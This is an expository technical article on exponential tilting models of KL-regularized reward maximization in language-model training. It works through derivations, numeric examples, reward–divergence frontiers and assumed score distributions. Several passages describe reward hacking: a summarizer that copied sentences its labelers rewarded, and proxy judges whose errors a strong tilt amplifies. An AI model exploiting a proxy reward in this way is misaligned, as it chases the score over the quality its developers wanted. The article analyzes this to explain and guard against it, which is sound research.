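# Exponential tilting models of KL-regularized reward maximization

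## The objective with a KL penalty and its reweighted solution

Exponential tilting models of KL-regularized reward maximization describe mathematically what reinforcement learning does to a language model when developers reward high scores and penalize drift from the starting model. Their shared premise is that this training, if it worked perfectly, would produce the starting model's distribution with the probability of each output multiplied by an exponential of its reward. This formula gives the reward a trained model should earn and the distance it should have moved from the starting model. With further assumptions, it also bears on whether the quality developers wanted rises along with the score they optimized, which matters more to them.

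### Base policy, proxy reward and penalty

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. Its distribution before optimization is the base policy, π0. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for picking actions, and here an action is a whole output.) To improve on π0, developers need a way to score outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people to compare outputs and then fit a reward model to the answers. The reward model is usually a second network that maps each output y to a number r(y). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labelers pick the best of four texts and trained the reward model to predict their picks.

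That number is a proxy reward. The gold reward, g, is what the developers want, and it usually costs too much to measure on every output. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drafted clinical notes, which a language-model judge grades in place of a physician. The proxy and gold rewards can differ widely. In one summarization run by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, yet the model copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers had checked mainly for copying, which is quick, and so had rewarded something other than a good summary.

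The usual reason for the penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues had the same worry, because they had trained their reward model on text close to what the base policy produces and could not be sure its scores were reliable elsewhere. The penalty also preserved some randomness and, in their style tasks, where labelers judged only style, kept the text coherent and on topic.

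The penalty measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ log( π(y) / π0(y) ) ],

which is the expected log-ratio of the new probability to the old, taken under the new policy π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always gives one particular output, to which π0 assigned one chance in twenty, sits log 20 ≈ 3.0 nats away. A policy that sometimes gives an output π0 never would is infinitely far away. For scale, Ziegler and colleagues steered their two style tasks to 6 and 10 nats.

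The goal of training is then to maximize

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where β > 0 is the price of a nat in units of reward. Its inverse, t = 1/β, is the tilt strength. Real training averages J over many prompts, but if the policy can answer each prompt however it likes, the problem splits into a separate one for every prompt, all with the same β. The prompt can therefore stay out of the notation.

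### Why the tilt is the unique maximum

Give each output the weight π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Let Z be the sum of the weights, which is also the average of exp(r/β) under the base policy. Dividing by Z turns the weights into probabilities, and the result is the exponential tilt:

π_t(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β·log Z + β·log( π_t(y) / π0(y) ).

Now put this into J for an arbitrary policy π. The two terms in π0 cancel:

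J(π) = β·log Z + β·E_π[log(π_t/π0)] − β·E_π[log(π/π0)]

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_t).

Z does not depend on π, so maximizing J means minimizing KL(π‖π_t). A KL divergence is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. So π_t is the unique maximizer of J, and the maximum value is β·log Z.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, build a training method on this identity. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives many other results from the same short argument without calculus. The identity also implies that any policy π other than the tilt π_t falls short of the best possible J by exactly β·KL(π‖π_t).

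The argument requires Z to be finite. Dymetman notes that this always holds when there are finitely many outputs or the reward has an upper bound. A real language model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its Z is always finite. Z can be infinite when theorists replace the actual scores with a smooth distribution that has a heavy upper tail.

### Three outputs by hand

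Suppose the base policy has only three possible outputs, A, B and C. C is rare and scores best.

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Weight, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.294 | 0.700 | 0.031 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.285 | 1.847 | 0.081 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 1.004 | 0.421 | 20.171 | 0.888 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.384 | 1 | Z = 22.719 | 1 |

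At β = 1, the weight of B is 0.25·e and that of C is 0.05·e³. Expected reward rises from 0.40 under the base policy to 1.55, with a divergence of 0.68 nats, so J = 1.55 − 0.68 = 0.87, which equals log 2.384, as expected. Staying at the base policy would give J = 0.40. Always answering C would give a reward of 3 but a divergence of 3.0 nats, so J would be almost zero.

Halving β squares the exponential factors. Expected reward is now 2.74 and the KL divergence is 2.37 nats, so J = 2.74 − 0.5·2.37 = 1.56. Always answering C has become nearly as good, with J = 1.50. B's probability goes up and then down, from 0.25 to 0.285 to 0.081. A little more tilt raises an output's probability only while its reward is above the current expected reward, so B's probability starts to fall once the expected reward passes B's reward of 1.

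As β grows, every factor exp(r/β) tends to 1 and the tilt returns to the base policy. As β shrinks to zero, the tilt concentrates on the highest-reward output that π0 can produce, or, if several tie, on all of them in their base proportions. In the example, C already has all but about one part in a hundred million of the probability at β = 0.1. Ji and colleagues describe this second limit as a distribution proportional to exp(r) alone, which does not follow from their own formula. That distribution would give A and B about 16% of the probability between them in the example, but under the formula their share goes to zero.

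Errors in the proxy do their damage when β is small. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a base policy that rarely gives a bad output and a judge that mistakenly scores bad outputs above good ones. Suppose 1% of the base policy's outputs are bad, and the judge scores them 1 when their true score is −1. Good outputs have a true score of 0, and the judge scores them correctly. The judge's average error on samples from the base policy is only 0.02. But the tilt multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(1/β), so half of all outputs are bad once β falls to about 0.22.

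### Shifting and rescaling the reward

Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies every weight and Z by exp(c/β), so the factor cancels and the tilted policy doesn't change. J increases by c for every policy. The tilted probabilities in the table would be the same with rewards of 10, 11 and 13.

The constant added to the reward can even differ from prompt to prompt, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves. This is useful because the constant cannot be determined from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model for such data, sets the probability that a person prefers y1 to y2 at 1/(1 + exp(r(y2) − r(y1))), which depends only on the difference in reward. Two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt therefore fit the comparisons equally well and lead to the same tilt.

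Multiplying every reward by k has the same effect on the tilt as dividing β by k, since exp(k·r/β) = exp(r/(β/k)). For example, doubling the rewards at β = 1 gives the β = 0.5 column of the table. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward to a variance of 1 under the base policy, then used β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. These values imply strong tilts. At β = 0.1, the odds between two summaries whose rewards differ by one standard deviation change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

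Transforming the reward in a way that preserves only the ranking of outputs changes the solution. If C's reward drops from 3 to 2, C is still the best output, but its tilted probability at β = 1 falls from 0.42 to 0.21.

### Where the formula comes from

The distribution is much older than language models. In statistical mechanics, a system in contact with a heat bath occupies each state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. If reward is treated as negative energy, β is the temperature. Physicists write β for the inverse temperature, and some machine-learning papers do too, so the β of Dandapanthula and colleagues is t here. In actuarial science the same reweighting is called the Esscher transform, after F. Esscher, who introduced it in 1932. By the Gibbs variational principle, the tilted distribution maximizes t·E_π[r] − KL(π‖π0),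 which is J divided by β. The maximum value is log Z, which as a function of t is the cumulant generating function of the reward.

Control theorists arrived at the formula in the mid-2000s. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov let a controller change the transition probabilities of a random process and penalized it by the KL divergence from the uncontrolled probabilities. The optimal transition probabilities are the uncontrolled ones multiplied by exp(−v) and renormalized, where v is the lowest expected total cost from the next state onward. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, worked with whole trajectories and found a minimum cost of −log Z. Kappen had published a related result for continuous systems in 2005.

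Todorov's stepwise form also applies to text, since a language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The tilted probability of the next token is its base probability times the average of exp(r/β) over π0's possible continuations after that token, renormalized. The tilted distribution is therefore still a token-by-token model, but computing it exactly requires averaging over every continuation.

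Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought KL control to pretrained sequence models, tuning them to compose melodies and design molecules. They maximized E[r]/c − KL, so their c is β, and they wanted the penalty because hand-made rewards "cannot be fully trusted". Dymetman writes that the language-model literature largely rediscovered the exponential form independently. However, citations connect at least one paper to earlier work by Todorov and Kappen. Ziegler and colleagues, who state the tilted optimum explicitly, credit their penalty to Jaques and colleagues, who cite both.

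Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted policy as the posterior. Their derivation treats exp(r) as a probability, which requires a reward that never exceeds zero. Any reward that is bounded above can be shifted to meet this requirement, because subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the tilted policy.

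Korbak and colleagues go further. Without the penalty, the optimal policy gives only the top-scoring output, and they argue that this would be wrong even if the reward were perfect. They therefore consider the penalty essential to the method rather than a patch on it. This is debatable, since they concede in a footnote that there is a case for wanting only the single best output in translation or summarization, and a developer who wants variety could write it into the reward. The tilt is the same whether π0 deserves preserving for its own sake or only marks the region where the proxy is believable.

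Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, solves the formula for the reward. The tilt is hard to use directly because estimating Z takes a lot of computation. But Z cancels in the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, which equals β times the difference in their log-ratios log(π_t/π0). In the table at β = 1, the log-ratios are 2.13 for C and −0.87 for A, and they differ by 3, the original difference in reward. Putting these differences into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that developers can minimize on preference data without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

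### What the model idealizes

The proof allows π to be any distribution. A network with a fixed set of parameters can represent only some distributions, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the tilt may not be one of them. Because the identity holds for every π, the best distribution the network can represent is still the one with the smallest KL(π‖π_t).

Exact optimization is the other large assumption. Ji and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees a training run will reach the optimum, and they criticize DPO's derivation for starting from the optimum. The formula also holds r and β fixed, but both can change in practice. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during some runs, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence. Theorists use the tilt anyway because it makes calculation possible. Dandapanthula and colleagues call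 it a "simplifying assumption" that post-training against a reward produces the tilt, and they derive their guarantees from that assumption.

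## Exact expected reward and KL divergence as functions of β

Under the tilt, the expected proxy reward and the divergence from the base policy both follow from a single function of the tilt strength t = 1/β:

ψ(t) = log E_π0[ exp(t·r(y)) ].

ψ is log Z, the cumulant generating function from the previous section. Its derivatives at t = 0 are the cumulants of the reward under the base policy. The first three are the mean, the variance σ², and the third cumulant κ3, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean and measures skew. ψ depends only on the distribution of rewards under the base policy, so two models that write very different text but have the same reward distribution have the same curve of reward against divergence.

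### Deriving reward, variance and divergence

Differentiating the logarithm gives

ψ′(t) = E_π0[r·exp(t·r)] / E_π0[exp(t·r)].

The denominator is Z, and exp(t·r)/Z is the factor by which the tilt multiplies each base probability. The ratio is therefore the average reward under the tilted policy:

R(t) = E_πt[r] = ψ′(t).

A second differentiation, using the quotient rule, gives

R′(t) = ψ″(t) = E_πt[r²] − R(t)² = Var_πt(r).

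So the rate at which expected reward rises with t is the variance of the reward under the current tilt. Because this variance is positive, a weaker penalty always means a higher expected proxy reward, unless every output has the same score and the variance is zero.

For the divergence, start from the log-ratio log(π_t(y)/π0(y)) = t·r(y) − ψ(t) and average it under π_t:

D(t) = KL(π_t‖π0) = t·R(t) − ψ(t).

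In the example from the previous section, outputs A, B and C have base probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 3, so ψ(t) = log(0.70 + 0.25·e^t + 0.05·e^(3t)).

| t | β | ψ(t) | Expected reward R(t) | Variance ψ″(t) | Divergence D(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 0 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.290 | 0.812 | 1.159 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.869 | 1.549 | 1.677 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.123 | 2.745 | 0.537 | 2.367 |
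| 4 | 0.25 | 9.006 | 2.996 | 0.007 | 2.980 |

The variance triples by t = 1, where the policy often gives either A or C, then falls sharply as the policy shifts toward C. Expected reward therefore rises fastest around t = 1 and barely changes after t = 2.

### The Legendre transform

The divergence can also be written as a function of the reward it achieves, without mentioning t. The Legendre transform of ψ is

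ψ*(a) = max over t of [ t·a − ψ(t) ].

To picture it, plot ψ against t and draw a straight line through the origin with slope a. The quantity in brackets is the vertical gap between the line and the curve, and ψ*(a) is the widest gap. Because ψ″ is positive, the curve bends upward, so the gap is widest at the one point where the curve's own slope equals a, that is, where R(t) = a. At that point the gap is t·R(t) − ψ(t), which is D(t). Hence

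D(t) = ψ*(R(t)).

In the example, a line with slope 1.549 has height 1.549 at t = 1, while the curve has height 0.869, a gap of 0.680 nats.

The same function appears in Cramér's theorem, a result in probability theory about averages. Draw n outputs independently from the base policy and average their scores. For large n the average is almost always near R(0), so an average of at least some higher value a is improbable. To see how improbable, take any t ≥ 0. Whenever the average reaches a, exp(t × the sum of the scores) is at least exp(t·n·a). The expected value of that exponential is exp(n·ψ(t)), so Markov's inequality gives

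P(average ≥ a) ≤ exp( −n·[t·a − ψ(t)] ).

With the best choice of t, the exponent becomes −n·ψ*(a). By Cramér's theorem, −(1/n)·log P(average ≥ a) approaches ψ*(a) as n grows, so the bound's exponential rate is exact in the limit. In the example, the chance that 100 base outputs average 1.549 or more is at most e^(−68), or about 3 in 10³⁰.

The two meanings of ψ* coincide because n base samples can average a only if they look like samples from some distribution with mean a. The log-probability that they look like a given distribution is about −n times its KL divergence from the base policy, and the tilt has the smallest divergence of all distributions with mean a. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument for a simplified language model that draws its tokens independently and has a reward that adds up over tokens. The paper proves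 that the tilt's KL divergence per token is the rate at which a given average reward becomes improbable under the base model as outputs get longer.

### The penalty as the slope of the frontier

Differentiating D(t) = t·ψ′(t) − ψ(t), the two ψ′ terms cancel and leave

D′(t) = t·ψ″(t).

Since R′(t) = ψ″(t), dividing one by the other removes the variance altogether:

dR/dD = 1/t = β.

So if we plot expected reward against KL divergence, the tilted policies trace a curve whose slope at each point is the β that produces that policy. This matches β's role in the objective as the penalty per nat of divergence. The optimal policy is the point on the curve beyond which further divergence from π0 would add less than β units of reward per nat.

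Moving right along the curve raises t and lowers β. The slope equals β, so it falls steadily and the curve is concave. At D = 0, where the policy is the base policy, the slope is infinite. In the example, the first 0.116 nats add 0.41 to expected reward, while the 0.61 nats between t = 2 and t = 4 add only 0.25. Between t = 1 and t = 2, the reward rises by 1.196 and the divergence by 1.687. The average slope is therefore 0.71, which must lie between the values of β at the two endpoints, 1 and 0.5.

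When some output attains the maximum reward, the curve stops at a finite divergence, beyond which the reward can't increase. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that D(t) then approaches −log of the base probability of the top-scoring outputs. For C, this limit is log 20, or about 3.0 nats.

### Why no policy lies above the curve

So far the curve describes only the tilted policies, and some cleverer policy might still get more reward at the same divergence. The previous section's identity, J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_t), rules this out, because it holds for every policy π. It is a special case of Dymetman's KL identity, which compares a policy's divergences from any two tilts; here one of the two is the base policy. With J written out and both sides divided by β, it becomes

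KL(π‖π_t) = KL(π‖π0) − t·E_π[r] + ψ(t).

The left side can't be negative. Rearranging gives, for every policy π and every t > 0,

E_π[r] ≤ β·KL(π‖π0) + β·ψ(t).

On the plot of reward against divergence, no policy lies above the line with slope β and intercept β·ψ(t), where β·ψ(t) is the maximum of the penalized objective J. The tilted policy π_t lies on this line because R(t) = β·D(t) + β·ψ(t). Each value of t gives another such line, which touches the curve traced by the tilted policies at one point.

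If a policy π has divergence d, choosing t so that D(t) = d turns the inequality into E_π[r] ≤ R(t). The tilted policies therefore trace the reward–KL frontier, the highest expected reward attainable at each divergence. Equality requires KL(π‖π_t) = 0, so only π_t attains this maximum. In the example, the inequality at t = 1 implies that no policy's expected reward exceeds its divergence by more than 0.869.

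### Setting a budget instead of a penalty

Some theorists, including Yang and colleagues, maximize expected reward under a KL budget, KL(π‖π0) ≤ d. The frontier shows that this gives the same policies as the penalty. Since D′(t) = t·ψ″(t) is positive, D rises strictly with t, so each budget below the frontier's end corresponds to exactly one t, and the tilt at that t is the best policy within the budget. Conversely, the optimal policy for a penalty β is also optimal for a budget of D(1/β). The coefficient β is the Lagrange multiplier for the budget constraint.

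Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proves the budget version for a different problem, which is to find the largest average cost a random system, such as a queue, could have if its true distribution lay within KL divergence d of the assumed one. The formulas are the same when reward replaces cost and the base policy replaces the assumed distribution. The maximum average reward is then ψ′(t), where t solves t·ψ′(t) − ψ(t) = d.

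Doubling every reward doubles the effective tilt under a fixed β but doesn't change the best policy within a fixed KL budget, since the same policy still scores highest. Ziegler and colleagues in effect set such a budget when they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence. The same policy can also be specified by its expected reward. Dymetman favors this when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because the expected reward is then the share of correct answers. The β needed to reach 90% correct depends on the base policy. It is about 0.23 if the base policy is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

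Each prompt has its own ψ and its own frontier, so with many prompts it also matters how the KL budget is divided among them. Yang and colleagues give every prompt the same budget, which makes β vary by prompt. If the budget instead applies to the average divergence, the best policy uses one β for all prompts. If β differed between two prompts, their frontiers would have different slopes, and moving a little divergence from the flatter one to the steeper one would raise the average reward. Training with a KL penalty normally uses one β for all prompts, so it corresponds to a budget on the average divergence. The slope of the averaged frontier is still β.

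The equivalence between a KL budget and a KL penalty fails at the end of the frontier. A budget larger than −log of the total base probability of the top-scoring outputs no longer limits the expected reward. If several outputs tie for the top score, many policies are optimal under such a budget, while any positive penalty still gives a single optimum.

### Near-optimal policies are close to the tilt

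Substituting ψ(t) = t·R(t) − D(t) into the last identity gives an exact account of how any policy π differs from the tilt:

KL(π‖π_t) = t·[ R(t) − E_π[r] ] + [ KL(π‖π0) − D(t) ].

The first bracket is the reward that π gives up compared with the tilt, and the second is the extra divergence it uses. If π stays within the budget D(t), the second bracket is zero or negative. If its reward also falls short by at most ε, then

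KL(π‖π_t) ≤ t·ε.

By a lemma of Yang and colleagues, any training method that achieves nearly the maximum reward at a given KL divergence must produce a policy close to the tilted distribution.

This guarantee weakens as β decreases. At β = 1, a shortfall of 0.05 in reward puts the policy within 0.05 nats of the tilt. At β = 0.03, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit posts, the same shortfall allows up to 1.7 nats. The bound is an equality when π has the same divergence as the tilt, so at a small β a policy can look almost optimal on a plot of reward against divergence and still be a noticeably different distribution.

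Yang and colleagues apply the lemma to best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In their simplified setting, its per-token divergence from the tilt goes to zero as outputs get longer, provided n grows exponentially with length. In numerical tests on randomly generated base distributions and rewards, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilt for every n up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 possible outputs.

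In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare a method with the tilt at equal expected reward instead of equal divergence. The method, Best-of-Poisson, draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of outputs and keeps the best. For scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, they find numerically that it needs at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the tilt to reach the same expected reward. With equal rewards the first bracket is zero, so this extra divergence equals the divergence of Best-of-Poisson from the tilt. Best-of-Poisson therefore has almost the same distribution as the tilt, and developers can sample from it without computing Z.

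### Gains from a small tilt

Close to the base policy, the frontier has nearly the same shape for all score distributions whose ψ is finite around zero. Write μ for the mean reward under π0 and expand ψ in powers of t:

ψ(t) = μ·t + σ²·t²/2 + κ3·t³/6 + …

Differentiating gives the reward, and t·R(t) − ψ(t) gives the divergence:

R(t) = μ + σ²·t + κ3·t²/2 + …

D(t) = σ²·t²/2 + κ3·t³/3 + …

Reward rises in proportion to t, whereas divergence starts from its minimum of zero and so rises only as t². The gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence. For the next term, solve the second series for t:

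t = √(2D)/σ − 2κ3·D/(3σ⁴) + …

Then substitute this into R(t). The term σ²·t contributes σ·√(2D) − 2κ3·D/(3σ²), and κ3·t²/2 contributes κ3·D/σ². Together,

R − μ ≈ σ·√(2D) + κ3·D/(3σ²).

Lam derives this expansion, with an error of order D^(3/2), and concludes that the square root of KL divergence is the right scale for first-order effects. To leading order, half a nat of divergence raises expected reward by about one standard deviation of the base policy's scores.

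In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) prove a more general expansion for any quality measured along the tilt, which reduces to Lam's when that quality is the proxy itself. They also explain why the skew term is so small. If high scores form the longer tail, tilting raises the variance, which adds κ3·D/σ² to the gain. But it also makes the divergence grow faster, so t is smaller for a given D, which cancels two-thirds of the addition.

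The example has σ² = 0.54 and κ3 = 0.888, and the approximation can be compared with the exact gain:

| t | Divergence D | Exact gain | σ·√(2D) | With skew term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.116 | 0.412 | 0.354 | 0.417 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 1.149 | 0.857 | 1.230 |
| 2 | 2.367 | 2.345 | 1.599 | 2.896 |

At a KL divergence of about 0.1 nats, the two-term formula is off by just over 1%. At 2.4 nats it predicts an expected reward of 3.30, although no output scores above 3. Choi and colleagues test their forecasts only up to 0.10 nats and treat the expansion as strictly local. Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, at 6 and 10 nats, are far outside that range. Forecasts there require the full function ψ, especially its behavior at large t, which depends on the upper tail of the scores.

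Choi and colleagues integrate D′(t) = t·ψ″(t) to show that if the variance of the reward stays between v₋ and v₊ up to t, then D(t) lies between v₋·t²/2 and v₊·t²/2. The less the variance changes, the more nearly √D is proportional to t. In the example, the variance ranges from 0.54 to 1.68 for t up to 1, so D(1) must lie between 0.27 and 0.84 nats, and its true value is 0.68.

The expansion also reconciles two growth rates from research on robust optimization. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) reports that the worst-case change in expected cost grows as the square root of the parameter when the problem has a divergence budget, but linearly when it has a penalty. Both rates hold for the same tilted policies, whose gain is about σ·√(2D) in terms of the budget D and about σ²·t in terms of the inverse penalty t.

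### The gain as a sum of two divergences

KL divergence isn't symmetric. D(t) is the average log-ratio under the tilted policy, and KL(π0‖π_t) takes the average under the base policy instead. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, relate the gain in reward to both. Start from the previous section's formula for the reward,

r(y) = β·log( π_t(y)/π0(y) ) + β·ψ(t).

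Averaging under π_t gives

R(t) = β·KL(π_t‖π0) + β·ψ(t).

Averaging under π0 reverses the sign of the divergence:

R(0) = −β·KL(π0‖π_t) + β·ψ(t).

Subtract the second from the first, and ψ drops out:

R(t) − R(0) = β·[ KL(π_t‖π0) + KL(π0‖π_t) ].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.680 and 0.469 nats, and the exact gain is their sum, 1.149. At β = 0.5, they are 2.367 and 2.323 nats, and the exact gain is half their sum, 2.345.

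Geometrically, the identity splits the area of a rectangle into two parts. On a plot of R against the tilt strength from 0 to t, the rectangle has its base at level R(0), width t and height R(t) − R(0). The part below the curve has area ψ(t) − t·R(0), which equals KL(π0‖π_t), and the part above it has area D(t).

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their result "disproves the previously believed scaling" of reward gain with √KL, which earlier experiments had reported. The identity alone doesn't show this. It has β in front, and β changes along the frontier, so the formula can hide a square root. Gaussian scores are the clearest case. For them ψ(t) = μ·t + σ²·t²/2 exactly, and R is a straight line in t. The line divides the rectangle into two equal triangles, so both divergences equal D = σ²·t²/2, and the identity reads

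gain = 2·β·D.

From D = σ²·t²/2 it follows that β = 1/t = σ/√(2D). Substituting,

gain = 2D·σ/√(2D) = σ·√(2D).

For Gaussian scores, the identity gives the square-root law exactly at every divergence. For other scores with ψ finite around zero, it gives the same law at small divergences, because both KL divergences are then close to σ²·t²/2. With Gaussian scores, the tilt achieves the earlier square-root upper bound, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe that bound as one that no policy can achieve.

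The square root isn't a general law. If the gain were c·√D at every divergence, with c constant, the slope of the frontier would be c/(2√D). Setting this equal to 1/t gives D = c²·t²/4, so D′(t) = c²·t/2. Since D′(t) also equals t·ψ″(t), the variance would have to stay at c²/2 however strong the tilt, and only Gaussian scores have constant variance under tilting. A real language model has finitely many outputs and a highest score, so its variance must eventually fall toward zero and its frontier must flatten. In the example, the ratio of gain to √D starts at 1.04, rises to 1.52 at t = 2 and falls to 1.50 by t = 4, when the reward has almost reached its ceiling.

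## Proxy reward curves under assumed score distributions

The formulas above turn ψ into a curve of expected proxy reward against KL divergence. Finding ψ is harder, because at a strong tilt it depends on scores that the base policy almost never produces. Theorists therefore assume a distribution for the scores. Four simple distributions have exact solutions, and their curves range from one that ends abruptly to one that rises almost linearly.

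### Four exact solutions

Gaussian scores with mean μ and variance σ² follow the square-root law exactly, as the previous section showed. Since ψ(t) = μt + σ²t²/2, we have R(t) = μ + σ²t and D(t) = σ²t²/2, so the gain is σ√(2D). The tilt shifts the distribution up by σ²t without changing its variance. The gain has no upper bound, but doubling it requires four times the divergence.

A two-valued reward is 1 with base probability p and 0 otherwise. Then

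ψ(t) = log(1 − p + p·e^t), R(t) = p·e^t / (1 − p + p·e^t),

and the divergence is that between two biased coins:

D = R·log(R/p) + (1 − R)·log((1 − R)/(1 − p)).

As t grows, R tends to 1 and D to log(1/p), where the curve ends.

For scores spread uniformly over [0, 1], Z is the integral of e^(ts) from 0 to 1, which is (e^t − 1)/t. Differentiating its logarithm gives

R(t) = 1/(1 − e^(−t)) − 1/t, D(t) = t·R(t) − log((e^t − 1)/t).

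When t is large, the e^(−t) terms are negligible, so R ≈ 1 − 1/t and D ≈ log t − 1. The shortfall from the maximum score is then about exp(−(D + 1)), which shrinks by a factor of e with each additional nat. The approximation is already accurate at 1 nat, where it gives an expected score of 0.8647 and the exact value is 0.8646.

Exponential scores with mean 1 have density e^(−s), so Z is the integral of e^((t−1)s), which equals 1/(1 − t) for t below 1. Hence

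ψ(t) = −log(1 − t), R(t) = 1/(1 − t), D = R − 1 − log R.

The tilted scores are still exponential, with a larger mean. At t = 1 the integral diverges and the objective has no maximum. Suppose a policy keeps only the outputs scoring above s, which are a share e^(−s) of base outputs. Its KL divergence from the base is s nats, and its expected reward is higher by s. If the penalty is less than one unit of reward per nat, raising s always increases the objective, which therefore has no upper bound. With heavy-tailed scores, the objective has no maximum at any β.

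### Equal variance, different tails

Rescaling each distribution to a standard deviation of 1 makes the four curves comparable. The two-valued reward is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The entries are gains in expected reward, measured in standard deviations.

| Divergence D (nats) | Fair coin | Uniform | Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.148 |
| 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.447 | 0.516 |
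| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 3.51 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 3.46 | 8.22 |

At 0.01 nats the curves nearly coincide, because the leading term in Lam's expansion depends only on the variance. The exponential is slightly higher because of its skew. Its third cumulant is 2, so the next term adds 2D/3, or 0.007. The other three distributions are symmetric, so they start to differ only at the fourth cumulant, κ4, which multiplies the Gaussian gain by about 1 + κ4·D/12. Since κ4 is −2 for the coin and −1.2 for the uniform distribution, their gains differ from the Gaussian's by less than 2% even at 0.1 nats.

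At 2 nats, the largest gain is 3.5 times the smallest, and the slopes differ even more. The marginal gain per nat is 1.29 standard deviations for exponential scores, 0.50 for Gaussian, 0.17 for uniform and zero for the coin, which reaches its maximum gain at log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

The upper tail causes all of this. A policy that keeps only the top 13.5% of base outputs, in their base proportions, is also 2 nats from the base policy, because log(1/0.135) = 2. Its average score exceeds the base average by 1.50 standard deviations for uniform scores, 1.61 for Gaussian and 2.00 for exponential. The tilt does better than this cutoff by favoring the best outputs within the slice, so it depends on an even thinner part of the tail. Mroueh (2024) concludes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that no training algorithm can beat the square-root law unless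 the base scores have a fatter tail than a Gaussian.

Assuming a score distribution is risky at the penalties developers use. At β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, Gaussian scores with their normalized variance of 1 would give the optimal policy a KL divergence of 50 nats from the base policy and an average score ten standard deviations above the base policy's mean. The base policy would produce a score that high about once in 10²³ samples, so no feasible number of samples could show whether the scores are still Gaussian in that range.

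### Right-or-wrong rewards

The two-valued case is more than a toy, because developers now train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. The reward is often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The formula for R then has a simple reading in terms of odds:

R/(1 − R) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

At β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by 7.4. A base success rate of 50% rises to 88%, 10% rises to 45%, and 1% rises only to 7%. A prompt reaches even odds only if its base success rate is at least roughly e^(−1/β).

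Going from 90% to 100% requires little additional divergence. Going from 10% to 90% takes 1.76 nats, from 10% to 99% takes 2.22, and from 10% to 100% would take log 10 ≈ 2.30.

As β falls to zero, the tilt keeps only the top-scoring outputs, in their base proportions. Here those are the correct ones, so the limit is the base policy conditioned on success. A developer could sample from it without any training, by drawing from the base policy until an answer passes the check. Dymetman calls it the filtered model and shows that it is the closest perfectly correct policy to the base. The proof takes one line, because for any policy π that gives only correct outputs,

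KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖filtered) + log(1/p).

Any positive penalty, however small, therefore favors the filtered model over a policy that recites a single memorized answer, although both are always right.

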